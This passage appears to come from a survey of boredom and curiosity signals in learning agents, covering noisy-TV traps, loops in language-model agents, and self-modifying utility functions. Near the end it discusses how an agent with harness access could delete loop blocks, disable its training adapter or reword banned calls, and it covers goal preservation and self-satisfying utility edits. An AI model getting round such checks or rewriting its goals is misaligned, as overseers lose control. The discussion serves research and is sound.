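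Σ γ^(t − t₀) × ΔC(t + 1)

ΔC is the change in estimated reliability, and γ is the discount factor. If reliability stays the same, the reward is zero, however large the errors are.

Schmidhuber tested an agent with curiosity and boredom in a world with 100 states, whose responses were partly random and partly predictable. The agent's model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The agent soon found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on those, while random search wasted much of its time on the rest.

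The two rewards are easy to compare if E(n) stands for the model's average error on the nth visit to a place:

reward for error = E(n)

reward for improvement = E(n) − E(n + 1)

In a simple example, an agent can visit either a corridor or a screen. Its model's error in the corridor starts at 8 and halves with each visit, because the corridor always looks the same. The error at the screen stays at 6, because the screen shows a new random image every time.

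| Visit | Corridor, reward for error | Screen, reward for error | Corridor, reward for improvement | Screen, reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error goes to the corridor first. After one visit the reward there drops to 4, so the agent moves to the screen, where the reward stays at 6 forever, and it never learns the rest of the corridor. An agent rewarded for improvement stays in the corridor while there is more to learn, gets no reward from the screen, and leaves for any third place where it can learn more.

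In a world without such screens, though, rewarding error may work perfectly well.

### The noisy television

Curiosity worked well in most of the video games that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used to test it in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents learned from prediction error alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the score as a reward, or a signal that a game had ended. They still scored higher than random play in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen.

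In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The more bricks are missing, the harder the pattern is to predict, so the agent earned more reward by hitting more of them. Losing brought back the full wall, which the agent had seen many times and could predict easily. Starting again was therefore boring, so the agent learned to stay alive. When curious agents controlled both paddles in the tennis game Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

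Burda and colleagues had seen no trouble with noise in these games, so they built a test for it. They started with a nine-room maze that gave one point for reaching the last room. Agents that learned only from that point never found the room. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

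One of the methods in this test had some protection against noise. Its model predicted only the features of the scene that the agent could affect, so it would have left out a television flickering by itself. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that a remote control lets the agent affect the noise, so the noise can trap it again.

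Agents could also get distracted in environments that had no television. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find goals in 3D mazes where one available action was to fire. An agent rewarded for surprise learned to fire constantly, because firing produced interesting pictures. Savinov and colleagues call this "couch-potato" behaviour.

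Their remedy was to reward only observations that take some effort to reach. The agent remembers what it has seen during the episode, and a network estimates how many steps separate the current view from each remembered one. The agent gets no bonus if any remembered view is only a few steps away, which rules out changing the channel because that takes a single step. In newly generated mazes with very rare rewards, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the agent that kept firing. With no task reward at all, it covered at least four times as much ground.

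Several later methods avoid these failures, but the failures are still useful for judging a boredom signal because the agents that failed had one. They lost interest in ordinary corridors, as they should have, but never in the television. The signal therefore pushed them away from everything except the television, which they most needed to leave.

### Leaving and not getting back

Even a well-timed signal can lead an agent to leave a place it should return to. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued that curious agents use up their rewards as they explore. They described an agent that starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then happens to wander into the eastern one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still holds plenty of reward, but to reach it the agent would have to cross the half it already knows, which no longer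 gives any reward, and its network may have forgotten the way.

Ecoffet and colleagues called this **detachment**. Slowly restoring the reward in places the agent hasn't visited for a while might fix it, but they warned that the agent could then repeat the whole cycle indefinitely.

The other problem they described, **derailment**, affects an agent that does try to go back. Learning agents usually take some random actions to discover new things, and these can spoil a route that requires precision. If 5 per cent of actions go wrong at random and a single wrong action ruins the route, an agent completes a 20-step route about 36 per cent of the time and a 100-step route 0.6 per cent of the time. Cutting the randomness to 1 per cent raises the 100-step figure to 37 per cent, but *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the agent then hardly explores when it arrives.

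Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. It picks a promising one, returns to it without any random actions, and then explores from there. Ecoffet and colleagues tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. The best curious agents had averaged around 11,500 points. Go-Explore averaged about 43,800, and about 666,000 when the researchers also supplied information such as the character's position and the room number. In Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored above zero without a human demonstration or a simplified test, it averaged about 59,500 with similar help.

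Ecoffet and colleagues offered detachment and derailment as hypotheses, and these scores don't prove them, because Go-Explore also differed from earlier agents in other ways. For example, it trained in a version of the game without randomness, where repeating the same actions always leads to the same place.

Still, the two-maze argument applies to any agent that drops an activity before finishing it. If the fault-finder leaves a module half searched, it should record where it stopped and how to set up the tests again, because the boredom signal won't include that information.

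### Agents with an explicit boredom term

In most of these agents, boredom is just curiosity running out. A few researchers have built it as a separate part, which can be removed to see what changes.

Yu and colleagues compared an agent that earns a reward as the gap between its two predictive models closes with several simplified versions of it. Each agent spent 30,000 steps gathering experience in a simulated landscape that pulled it towards one point and pushed it away from others, then trained its world model on that experience. Over 128 runs, the average final prediction error was 1.24 per cent for the boredom-driven agents, 1.29 per cent for agents with a more standard reward for learning progress, and 22 per cent for agents that moved at random.

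The difference between 1.24 and 1.29 is statistically significant but very small. The large gap between curious and random agents is weaker evidence for curiosity than it looks, because agents whose rewards didn't depend on what they did also reached low error. Some of these agents received rewards copied from the boredom-driven agents' records for the same moment in the run, and their error was 1.30 per cent. Others received random numbers with an average of zero, and their error fell to 1.63 per cent.

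So agents with meaningless rewards achieved about 98 per cent of the improvement over random movement. Presumably a policy that favours certain actions, for whatever reason, pushes steadily enough to escape the central pull, while random movements cancel out. The boredom signal accounts for the rest, from 1.63 to 1.24 per cent. The landscape had no randomness in it, so the experiment can't show how well the signal would work with a source of randomness such as a television.

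*Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence that a boredom term can prevent fixation. The agent learns a map of its surroundings, where places a few steps apart should be close together. It also learns skills for travelling in different directions, and it gets a larger reward for a sequence of skills the further that sequence takes it on the map. By itself, this reward would favour the longest route the agent already knows.

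The boredom term is the average length of the practised routes as measured on the map:

B = average of Σ |φ(sₖ) − φ(sₖ₊₁)|

Here φ(s) is the position of place s on the map, and the sum runs over the steps of a route. Training the map to make B small pulls together the places along any route the agent uses often, so a familiar route becomes shorter on the map and the agent gets less reward for following it. If practice shrinks a corridor's length on the map from 20 units to 8, an unpractised route of 12 units becomes the better choice.

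With the boredom term, the agent explored three small mazes completely. When Erraqabi and colleagues set the term's weight to zero, the agent stopped at the end of the first corridor in the U-shaped maze and after the second room in the four-room maze, and it explored only one branch of the T-shaped maze. Nothing beyond those points gave more reward than the furthest place it had already reached, so it had no incentive to continue.

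This is a very direct demonstration, but it has limits. Erraqabi and colleagues show pictures of the learned maps but don't report how often the agent failed over repeated runs. The boredom term also improved the maps even when the agent could start anywhere and so didn't have to explore. Maps made without the term still got the order of the rooms wrong, so part of the benefit may come from having a better map. The signal also responds to how often the agent uses a route, not to whether it is still learning there, so it could make an agent abandon a route it could still learn from.

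### Measuring improvement when the world is noisy

Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement seems to have solved the television problem in 1991, nearly thirty years before Burda and colleagues demonstrated it. In practice, improvement is hard to measure. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, study a common one-step version:

reward = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

Here θₜ is the world model before it learns from an observation, θₜ₊₁ is the model afterwards, and e is the size of its error on that same observation.

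An agent can seem to improve if it's tested on the same observation it just learned from. Suppose a screen shows either 0 or 1 at random, and a model predicts 0.5, which is the best it can do. The screen shows 1, and learning moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards it, to 0.55. The error on that image has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent gets a reward of 0.05. But the model hasn't learned anything useful, since the next image is just as likely to be 0. Because a learner this simple always closes a tenth of the gap, its reward for improvement is just a tenth of its error, so the agent is again rewarded for watching a random screen.

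Bhaskara and Wang used a larger model to measure how much damage this can do. Their world is a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts just inside the random half and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the model's average error on the left half, where it could in principle learn every pattern. The table gives averages over five runs.

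| Reward | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error above a learned floor | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent almost all its time on noise, and its model ended up no better on the learnable half than an untrained one. Rewarding one-step improvement helped a great deal, but the agent still did worse than random movement on average, and in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single observation is a very unreliable way to tell whether the model has improved, so the agent keeps getting undeserved rewards in noisy cells.

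Random movement had an unusual advantage here. The grid has no walls and the learnable half is next to the starting point, so an agent moving at random soon wanders into it. Bhaskara and Wang say that such an agent would do much worse in a maze with obstacles, where reaching the learnable part takes a long, directed route. The result shows that a badly measured learning signal can be worse than none, but not that random movement is generally better.

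Their own reward subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain when the model has learned all it can:

reward = current error − estimated final error

In the corridor example, this would give rewards of 8, 4, 2 and so on in the corridor, where the final error is zero, and no reward at the screen, where the final error is 6. A second network, the critic, learns the estimate from the errors left after each update. It pools information from many visits and from neighbouring cells, so it doesn't depend on one observation. Its task is also easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn how hard a pattern is to predict, not the pattern itself. By step 400 its estimate for the random cells was within 5 per cent of the true value.

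In the table, however, the agent that sought out rarely visited cells spent more time in the learnable half than the random agent did, yet ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang say that it divided its attention between the two halves, but so did the random agent. They also tried a simpler critic that keeps a separate average for each cell. The agent with this critic reached an error of 1.91 while spending only 32.0 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, almost the same share as the agent with the one-step reward. The error clearly depends on more than time spent in the learnable half. The order of visits may also matter, since a network that trains on one observation at a time can forget earlier ones.

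Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured improvement in a different way and tested it more widely. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the world model at intervals. A second network learns what size of error to expect from the previous version of the model in each situation. The reward is

reward = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. The current model makes its prediction before it trains on the new observation, so it can't earn a reward by adjusting to an image it has just seen. On the screen of zeros and ones, both errors would be about 0.5 and the reward would average out at about zero.

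Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. They don't prove an upper limit, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the model has learned a lot.

In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, one image always led to the same next image and another led to a random one. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. With a method that estimates the noise and subtracts it, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and the agent would have preferred the random images for part of that time. In a 3D maze, with and without noise, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 7.6 per cent more places on average than those using the next best method.

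A driving task gave a more mixed result. Hou and colleagues added an action that replaced the agent's observations with random numbers, and measured how many combinations of position and speed each agent tried. Noise reduced the coverage of Learning Progress Monitoring from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent, while the method that models only what the agent can affect fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent. Without the noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth out of seven. With the noise it came first, but its lead was uncertain because the runner-up covered 61.0 per cent and Learning Progress Monitoring's results varied widely over only five runs.

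The clearest example of a working boredom signal comes from a test on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent's reward for learning faded as it finished exploring the rooms it could reach. After about 20 million steps it reached a new region, the reward rose sharply, and the agent went on to score. The older methods in the comparison needed at least 40 million steps to reach similar scores.

### Choosing a trigger

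In a world with little randomness, the choice of trigger for boredom doesn't matter much. Prediction error falls as the agent learns, so a signal that turns on when the error is low will move the agent along. More careful measures of progress add little there, as the tiny gain in Yu and colleagues' landscape suggests, and agents that use them can even explore less.

A program that looks for software faults will sooner or later meet a flaky test, one that passes or fails unpredictably on the same code. If the program gets bored only when its prediction errors shrink, it could rerun that test forever. Its boredom signal needs to respond to learning progress, measured over many runs. If the program measures improvement only on the result it has just trained on, it will seem to be learning from the flaky test.

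Even a well-measured learning-progress signal doesn't distinguish randomness from difficulty. Burda and colleagues point out that a world with no randomness will look random to an agent whose model is too simple or that can't see everything that matters. For instance, the test might fail only when another program is using the same file. Whether the failures are random or only look random, the signal makes the fault-finder give up on the test. Bhaskara and Wang count this as an advantage, because an agent with a limited model shouldn't waste time on what that model can't learn. But if the fault-finder later gains access to the file system's logs, the test becomes learnable, and the signal won't make it return. As with the two mazes, it would need a record of what it had given up on and a reason to look again.

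The balance between learning and the task is another weak point. Agents usually add the two rewards together:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The agent ignores its boredom if β is too small and neglects its task if β is too large. Burda and colleagues set β to 0.01 without tuning it and got better scores in four of the five games they tried. Nobody has a general rule for choosing β, although some ways of adding a reward leave the best policy for the task unchanged.

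Learning progress also doesn't measure whether the knowledge is useful. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents did well in video games partly because game designers tend to put the points where players will find something new. Faults in software aren't arranged that way, so the fault-finder could make steady progress at predicting how programmers format their comments without triggering its boredom signal, even if it never found another fault.

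## How language-model agents behave without a built-in boredom signal

The agents in those mazes and video games earned a reward for learning and moved on when it ran out. Agents built on language models usually have no such reward while they work. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding a second program, called a harness. The model writes a call, such as an instruction to run a test. The harness carries out the call, adds the call and its result to a transcript, and passes the transcript back to the model, which writes the next call. This continues until the model writes that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

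This cycle has no mechanism designed to make an agent less likely to repeat a call it has already tried. If the fault-finder worked this way, it would leave its module only when something in the transcript led the model to write a different call. A capable model might well do that, since it can read that yesterday's tests found nothing. These agents therefore give some idea of whether general competence can substitute for a boredom signal.

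### How often agents get stuck

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that government AI institutes from several countries tested two unnamed models on hacking puzzles. The institutes counted a run as repetitive if the agent made the same call with the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. Model E did this in 28.9 per cent of its runs and Model F in 12.4 per cent. They also measured how much text each reasoning step shared with the one before. The overlap passed 75 per cent at some point in 55.3 per cent of Model E's runs, but in only 3.6 per cent of Model F's. One agent announced on turn 71 that it was giving up because the system was unresponsive, then repeated the announcement word for word on turn 72.

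Model F usually failed by giving up. Model E looped far more but solved more of the puzzles in one of the two sets, 67.5 per cent against 56.5 per cent. An agent can lose as much by giving up too early as by persisting too long.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a different definition, under which a run contains a loop if the agent repeats any earlier call, even once and even many steps later, and gets exactly the same result. They tested agents on 300 programming puzzles that take a series of calls to solve. They also tried shortening the transcript by replacing the older part with a summary, as harnesses often do when it gets too long for the model.

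| Model | Runs with a loop, full transcript | Runs with a loop, summarised transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small by current standards, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger, though no longer Google's newest model. It looped least with a full transcript, but still did so in about a fifth of its runs. The two larger Qwen models solved far more puzzles than the smallest but did not loop clearly less. Competence therefore seems to help a little, but none of these models was competent enough to stop repeating itself.

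Runs with loops also fail more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 per cent of the runs in which it looped and 12 per cent of the others. The loops may not have caused the failures, because agents are more likely to fail hard puzzles and also have more time to repeat themselves on them. Seah and colleagues found much more repetition on hard tasks than on easy ones. A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more puzzles.

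### Why a failed call comes back

Agents sometimes loop because they have lost the record of what they did. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B at 300 points where it was about to choose its next call after a summary. It repeated its latest call 3.3 per cent of the time when they left that call and its result in the transcript, and 48.8 per cent of the time when they deleted them. Losing the record explains why summaries make loops more common, but not why the same model loops in 29 per cent of runs when it has the whole transcript.

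Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that a record of a failed call can itself cause a model to repeat the call. Gumaan tested six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by altering a correct call so that it would fail and measuring how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after the transcript showed it failing. The faulty call's average probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

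The main reason seems to be that language models tend to copy text that is already in front of them. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call alone accounted for 83 per cent of it. In tests on two of the models, a more helpful error message made no measurable difference, while one that quoted the faulty call made a repeat about twice as likely. The model was about 28 times as likely to write the call again after two failures as after one, and about 56 times as likely after three. A boredom signal should have the opposite effect, making each repetition less attractive than the last.

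These results seem to conflict, since a record of the last call prevented repeats in Chen and colleagues' test but encouraged them in Gumaan's. The two tests used models of different sizes, but the calls also came from different sources. Gumaan wrote the faulty calls, and no model would have chosen one as its most likely output before the failure appeared in the transcript. But when an agent makes a mistake itself and the harness deletes it, the agent returns to the context that led to the mistake and will probably make it again.

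Gumaan tested this too, by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the attempt | 80% | 8 |
| Shows the call and the error | 31% | 10 |
| Shows both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 14 |
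| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 8 |
| Shows both, but makes the failed text impossible to write | 8% | 10 |

Deleting the attempt caused by far the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely output, so an identical transcript produced an identical call. Some randomness would have made this less severe. The description did better than the full record, though with so few tasks that difference could be chance. Gumaan concludes that the transcript has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call itself.

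### Substitutes for boredom

The table also shows that repetition and success are only loosely connected. Banning the failed text cut exact repeats from 31 to 8 per cent, but the agent still solved ten tasks. One reason is that 18 per cent of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness needed a call, and a ban on repetition can't fix that. When the agent was instead instructed not to repeat itself, it solved four more tasks, but the fall in repetition was small enough to be chance, and Gumaan doesn't know why success rose.

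Chen and colleagues compared more remedies on Qwen3-8B with summarised transcripts. Most results come from a single run through the 300 puzzles, so differences of three or four percentage points in the share solved may be due to chance.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Puzzles solved | Steps per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Remind the agent when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
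| End the run when it is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Refuse to run exact repeats | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Make the model's choices more random | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Penalise repeats during training | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Train on the agent's own escapes from loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

A detector outside the model can identify a loop fairly easily. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. Getting the agent to do something else is harder. On these puzzles, reminders had no visible effect, and ending the run saved two steps per puzzle but did not increase the number solved.

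When the harness blocked repeated calls, loops almost disappeared among the calls that ran. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 per cent of puzzles, compared with 69.8 per cent without the block. It took nearly as many steps as before, many of them blocked calls. Boredom, by contrast, changes what people are inclined to do.

The training penalty comes closest to a boredom signal as defined at the start. The agent loses reward each time it repeats a call without learning anything from the result. Training with this penalty cut loops by about three quarters and steps by more than half, but the agent did not solve more puzzles.

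DeLoop, Chen and colleagues' method, also trains the agent in what to do instead of repeating a call. It searches the agent's past runs for loops and pairs each repeated call with the first later call that broke out of the loop. Training then makes the repeated call less likely relative to the escaping call. Nobody has to label the examples or say which runs succeeded. When Chen and colleagues replaced the escaping calls with unrelated ones, between 36 and 42 per cent of runs still contained a loop, compared with about 6 per cent with the real ones. Discouraging repetition therefore worked much better when the agent also learned what to do next.

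At this size, even DeLoop barely changed the share of puzzles solved. On 164 of the 300 puzzles, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1 per cent of its runs on those puzzles in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent took 13 steps to solve the same share. The extra ten steps had not helped, so the trained agent was right to stop, but it solved no larger share because it had no better approach to try instead.

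DeLoop did help larger models, raising the share of puzzles solved from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Most of this gain was recovery, since summarising the transcripts had lowered each model's score by about nine points. Still, it is the best evidence here that loops can cause failures, and that escaping them helps an agent that can do something useful afterwards.

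Training can also go too far. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each example, loops fell to 0.7 per cent of runs because the agent hardly did anything. It took only 1.6 steps per puzzle and solved just 19.3 per cent of the puzzles.

Some repeated calls are useful, such as when the fault-finder should rerun a test because a programmer has changed the code. Chen and colleagues don't count a repeat as a loop if it returns a new result, but DeLoop also reduced these informative repeats, from 10.6 to 5.8 per cent of steps. Their definition also has a version of the noisy-television problem, because a test that prints the exact time never gives the same result twice, so rerunning it never counts as a loop.

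### Breaking loops by accident

Randomness can break an agent out of a loop even if nothing detects the loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave OpenAI's models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which lock others in place. The agent had 20 moves to shift one target part. In a simulated version, Zenkri and Brock sometimes told GPT-4o the opposite of what its last move had done. It solved 23.3 per cent of trials when the reports were accurate and about 66 per cent when 40 per cent of them were false.

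Without false reports, the agent repeated a sequence of three or more moves in about 80 per cent of trials. At the 40 per cent noise level, repeated sequences were about a quarter less common. When a part is locked, nothing moves, so with an accurate report the agent sees the same state as before and tends to make the same choice. A false report changes the transcript, which fits Gumaan's conclusion that something has to differ after a failure. But the evidence for this explanation is a correlation across only 30 trials at each noise level, and Zenkri and Brock say their models are no longer state of the art.

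False reports would be a bad remedy for the fault-finder, because its list of faults at the end of the week would be largely wrong. They also stop helping if they are too frequent, and GPT-4o's success fell again when the rate of false reports passed 40 per cent.

More varied behaviour can come with worse results. When Seah and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, from the lowest value they tested to the highest, the number of different calls Model E made rose by about 142 per cent, but its average score fell by 39 per cent. An agent needs to switch from what isn't working to something with a reasonable chance of working, and more randomness alone doesn't help it tell the two apart.

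In the physical version of the puzzle, Zenkri and Brock compared OpenAI's o1 with a simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles. The strategy used each result to work out which parts were blocking which. It solved every trial, while o1 solved 80 per cent. The strategy had accurate reports and no boredom signal, so an agent that learns enough from its failures needs neither false information nor boredom to solve the puzzle.

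### Agents with nothing to do

An agent without a task might seem especially likely to stop or repeat itself, because it has no results to improve. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six leading models of that year a memory and a way to message a human operator, and let them choose what to do. Each model ran three times for ten cycles, starting each cycle with its notes from the previous one.

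The agents stayed active in all three patterns that Szeider describes. In seven runs, including all of those by GPT-5 and o3, they set themselves projects. In four they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in the other seven, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, they philosophised about their own nature. One o3 agent spent its run designing an algorithm based on ant trails. Its main new idea was a "negative pheromone", somewhat like a boredom signal, that would steer the ants away from bad routes.

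This is weak evidence that capable agents keep finding new things to do. The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose actively what to explore, so the agents were partly following instructions. The runs also lasted only ten cycles. The harness had a rough boredom signal that warned an agent when its reflections became too similar to earlier ones, but this rarely happened in such short runs. A model that turns to philosophy in all three runs has a strong preference for it, but might drop the subject by the hundredth cycle.

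### Whether boredom is already in there

A language model could also have picked up something like boredom from human writing without anyone designing it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then recorded the pattern of internal activity that distinguished each emotion from the rest. The list includes "bored", "restless" and "stuck", so the model has a measurable pattern for the concept of boredom.

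Some of these patterns affect what the model chooses. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, this means that if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the one with the raised score about 77 per cent of the time. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered the score by 303 points.

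The "bored" pattern would be a boredom signal by the functional definition if it grew stronger as a task went stale and made the model more likely to leave the task. The model's choices between activities can't show this, because it made them before starting anything. Sofroniew and colleagues study blackmail, cheating on tests and flattery in most detail, none of which involves leaving a stale task. Researchers could test this directly by tracking the "bored" pattern while an agent runs the same check hundreds of times, then strengthening it in the middle of a loop to see whether the agent moves on.

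It might not work like the bird's running average, because the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a pattern that tracked a character's lasting mood and found nothing convincing. The model can still look back at earlier parts of the transcript, so it might be able to tell roughly how long it had gone without progress. But it could lose that ability if a summary left those parts out.

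None of this shows that the model feels bored, and Sofroniew and colleagues stress the same point about emotions in general. Having the concept of boredom also doesn't mean that the model acts on it. When one test prompt included a complaint about having to write yet another boring sales report, Claude's reply began, "I think boring reports are still worth doing well!"

### Which remedies the agent could undo

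The trained Qwen models show that an agent can do much of what boredom does without a separate signal running while it works. Training with the penalty or the paired examples made the models repeat themselves less afterwards. These experiments support giving such agents some protection against repetition, since their general competence didn't provide enough. The experiments don't show that this protection has to be a constant drive, and a stronger agent that learned from each failure as well as the puzzle-solving strategy did might need no special protection.

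The location of the protection matters more when an agent can modify itself. Stuck detectors, refusals to run repeats and bans on failed text are all part of the harness. An agent that could change only its own model couldn't remove them, but one with access to the harness's code could delete them as easily as the fault-finder could delete its few lines.

An agent might also bypass an external block without deleting it. When Seah and colleagues removed one of their agents' tools, both models found simple substitutes, such as running system commands from inside a Python script. Gumaan checked whether the small model was disguising banned calls by rewording them and found that it wasn't. A more capable agent with a reason to repeat a banned call might reword it to avoid the block.

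Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by adding an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that can be kept separate from the original model. If an agent's designers stored the adapter separately, an agent with permission to change its own files could switch it off and go back to looping in more than half of its runs. Training is probably harder to undo when its effects are spread through the model, as they usually are.

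## What an agent that can edit its drives would do to the signal

An agent trained to avoid loops might be able to switch off the adapter that holds the training, and the fault-finder can delete its few lines of code, but neither will necessarily do so. An agent that plans ahead compares the futures it expects with and without the signal, so its choice depends on how it scores them.

The best-known argument on the subject, from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), is that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent's edit to itself affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, but even a small change to its goal does harm for just as long, judged by its current goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want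 to burn them, it would destroy the things it now wants to keep, so it has a good reason to refuse.

This argument gives the agent a reason to keep a boredom signal only if boredom is part of its goal. Otherwise the signal is more like an algorithm, which the agent should replace when it finds a better one.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, one of which could apply to boredom. If a utility function takes up a lot of storage, the agent may delete the parts it doesn't expect to use. An agent that was sure it would never get stuck could delete its dislike of monotony for that reason, though a few lines of code would save it very little space. (The other exceptions are a utility function that rewards the agent for changing it, and a taste for revenge that an agent gives itself to deter attackers.)

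### Three ways to score the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In their model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. The standard model of an agent includes only the first part. The agent can adopt any utility function at any time, and it keeps its current one by choosing it again.

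They compare three kinds of agent. A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes its edits won't change how it acts. A **realistic** agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how its edits will change its actions.

Suppose the fault-finder's utility function gives it 0.4 a day, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the faults it finds, and the agent weights each day at nine tenths of the day before. It could switch to a function that gives 1 a day whatever happens, and would then stop looking for faults after today.

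| Agent | Score if it keeps its function | Score if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 4 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Realistic | 4 | 0.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every day after the switch, which adds up to 10, the highest possible score. The realistic agent counts only today's faults, because it knows its edited self won't find any more. The ignorant agent expects to find the same faults either way.

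Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. A hedonistic agent can always get the maximum score by making itself satisfied with everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent to edits, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change to policies that are also optimal by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. If a new policy did worse after some possible observation, choosing it would lower the agent's expected score, so an optimal agent wouldn't choose it.

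The theorem about realistic agents needs strong assumptions. The agent has to foresee the effects of its edits and choose perfectly, where "optimal" means optimal according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The theorem also assumes that neither those beliefs nor the agent's utility function depends on which edits it makes, except through what it then does and observes.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails at a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time it fails. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not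 to press it, she still wants the wall blue, but her choice will prevent that.

The critic seems right if Marian's goal is that the wall ends up blue. But the theorem holds either way, because it is about agents that score the future by their present goal. It doesn't imply that every rational agent must do so.

### Boredom as a goal, a tool or a feeling

Everitt and colleagues don't discuss boredom, so the application of their results to it here is this reference's own.

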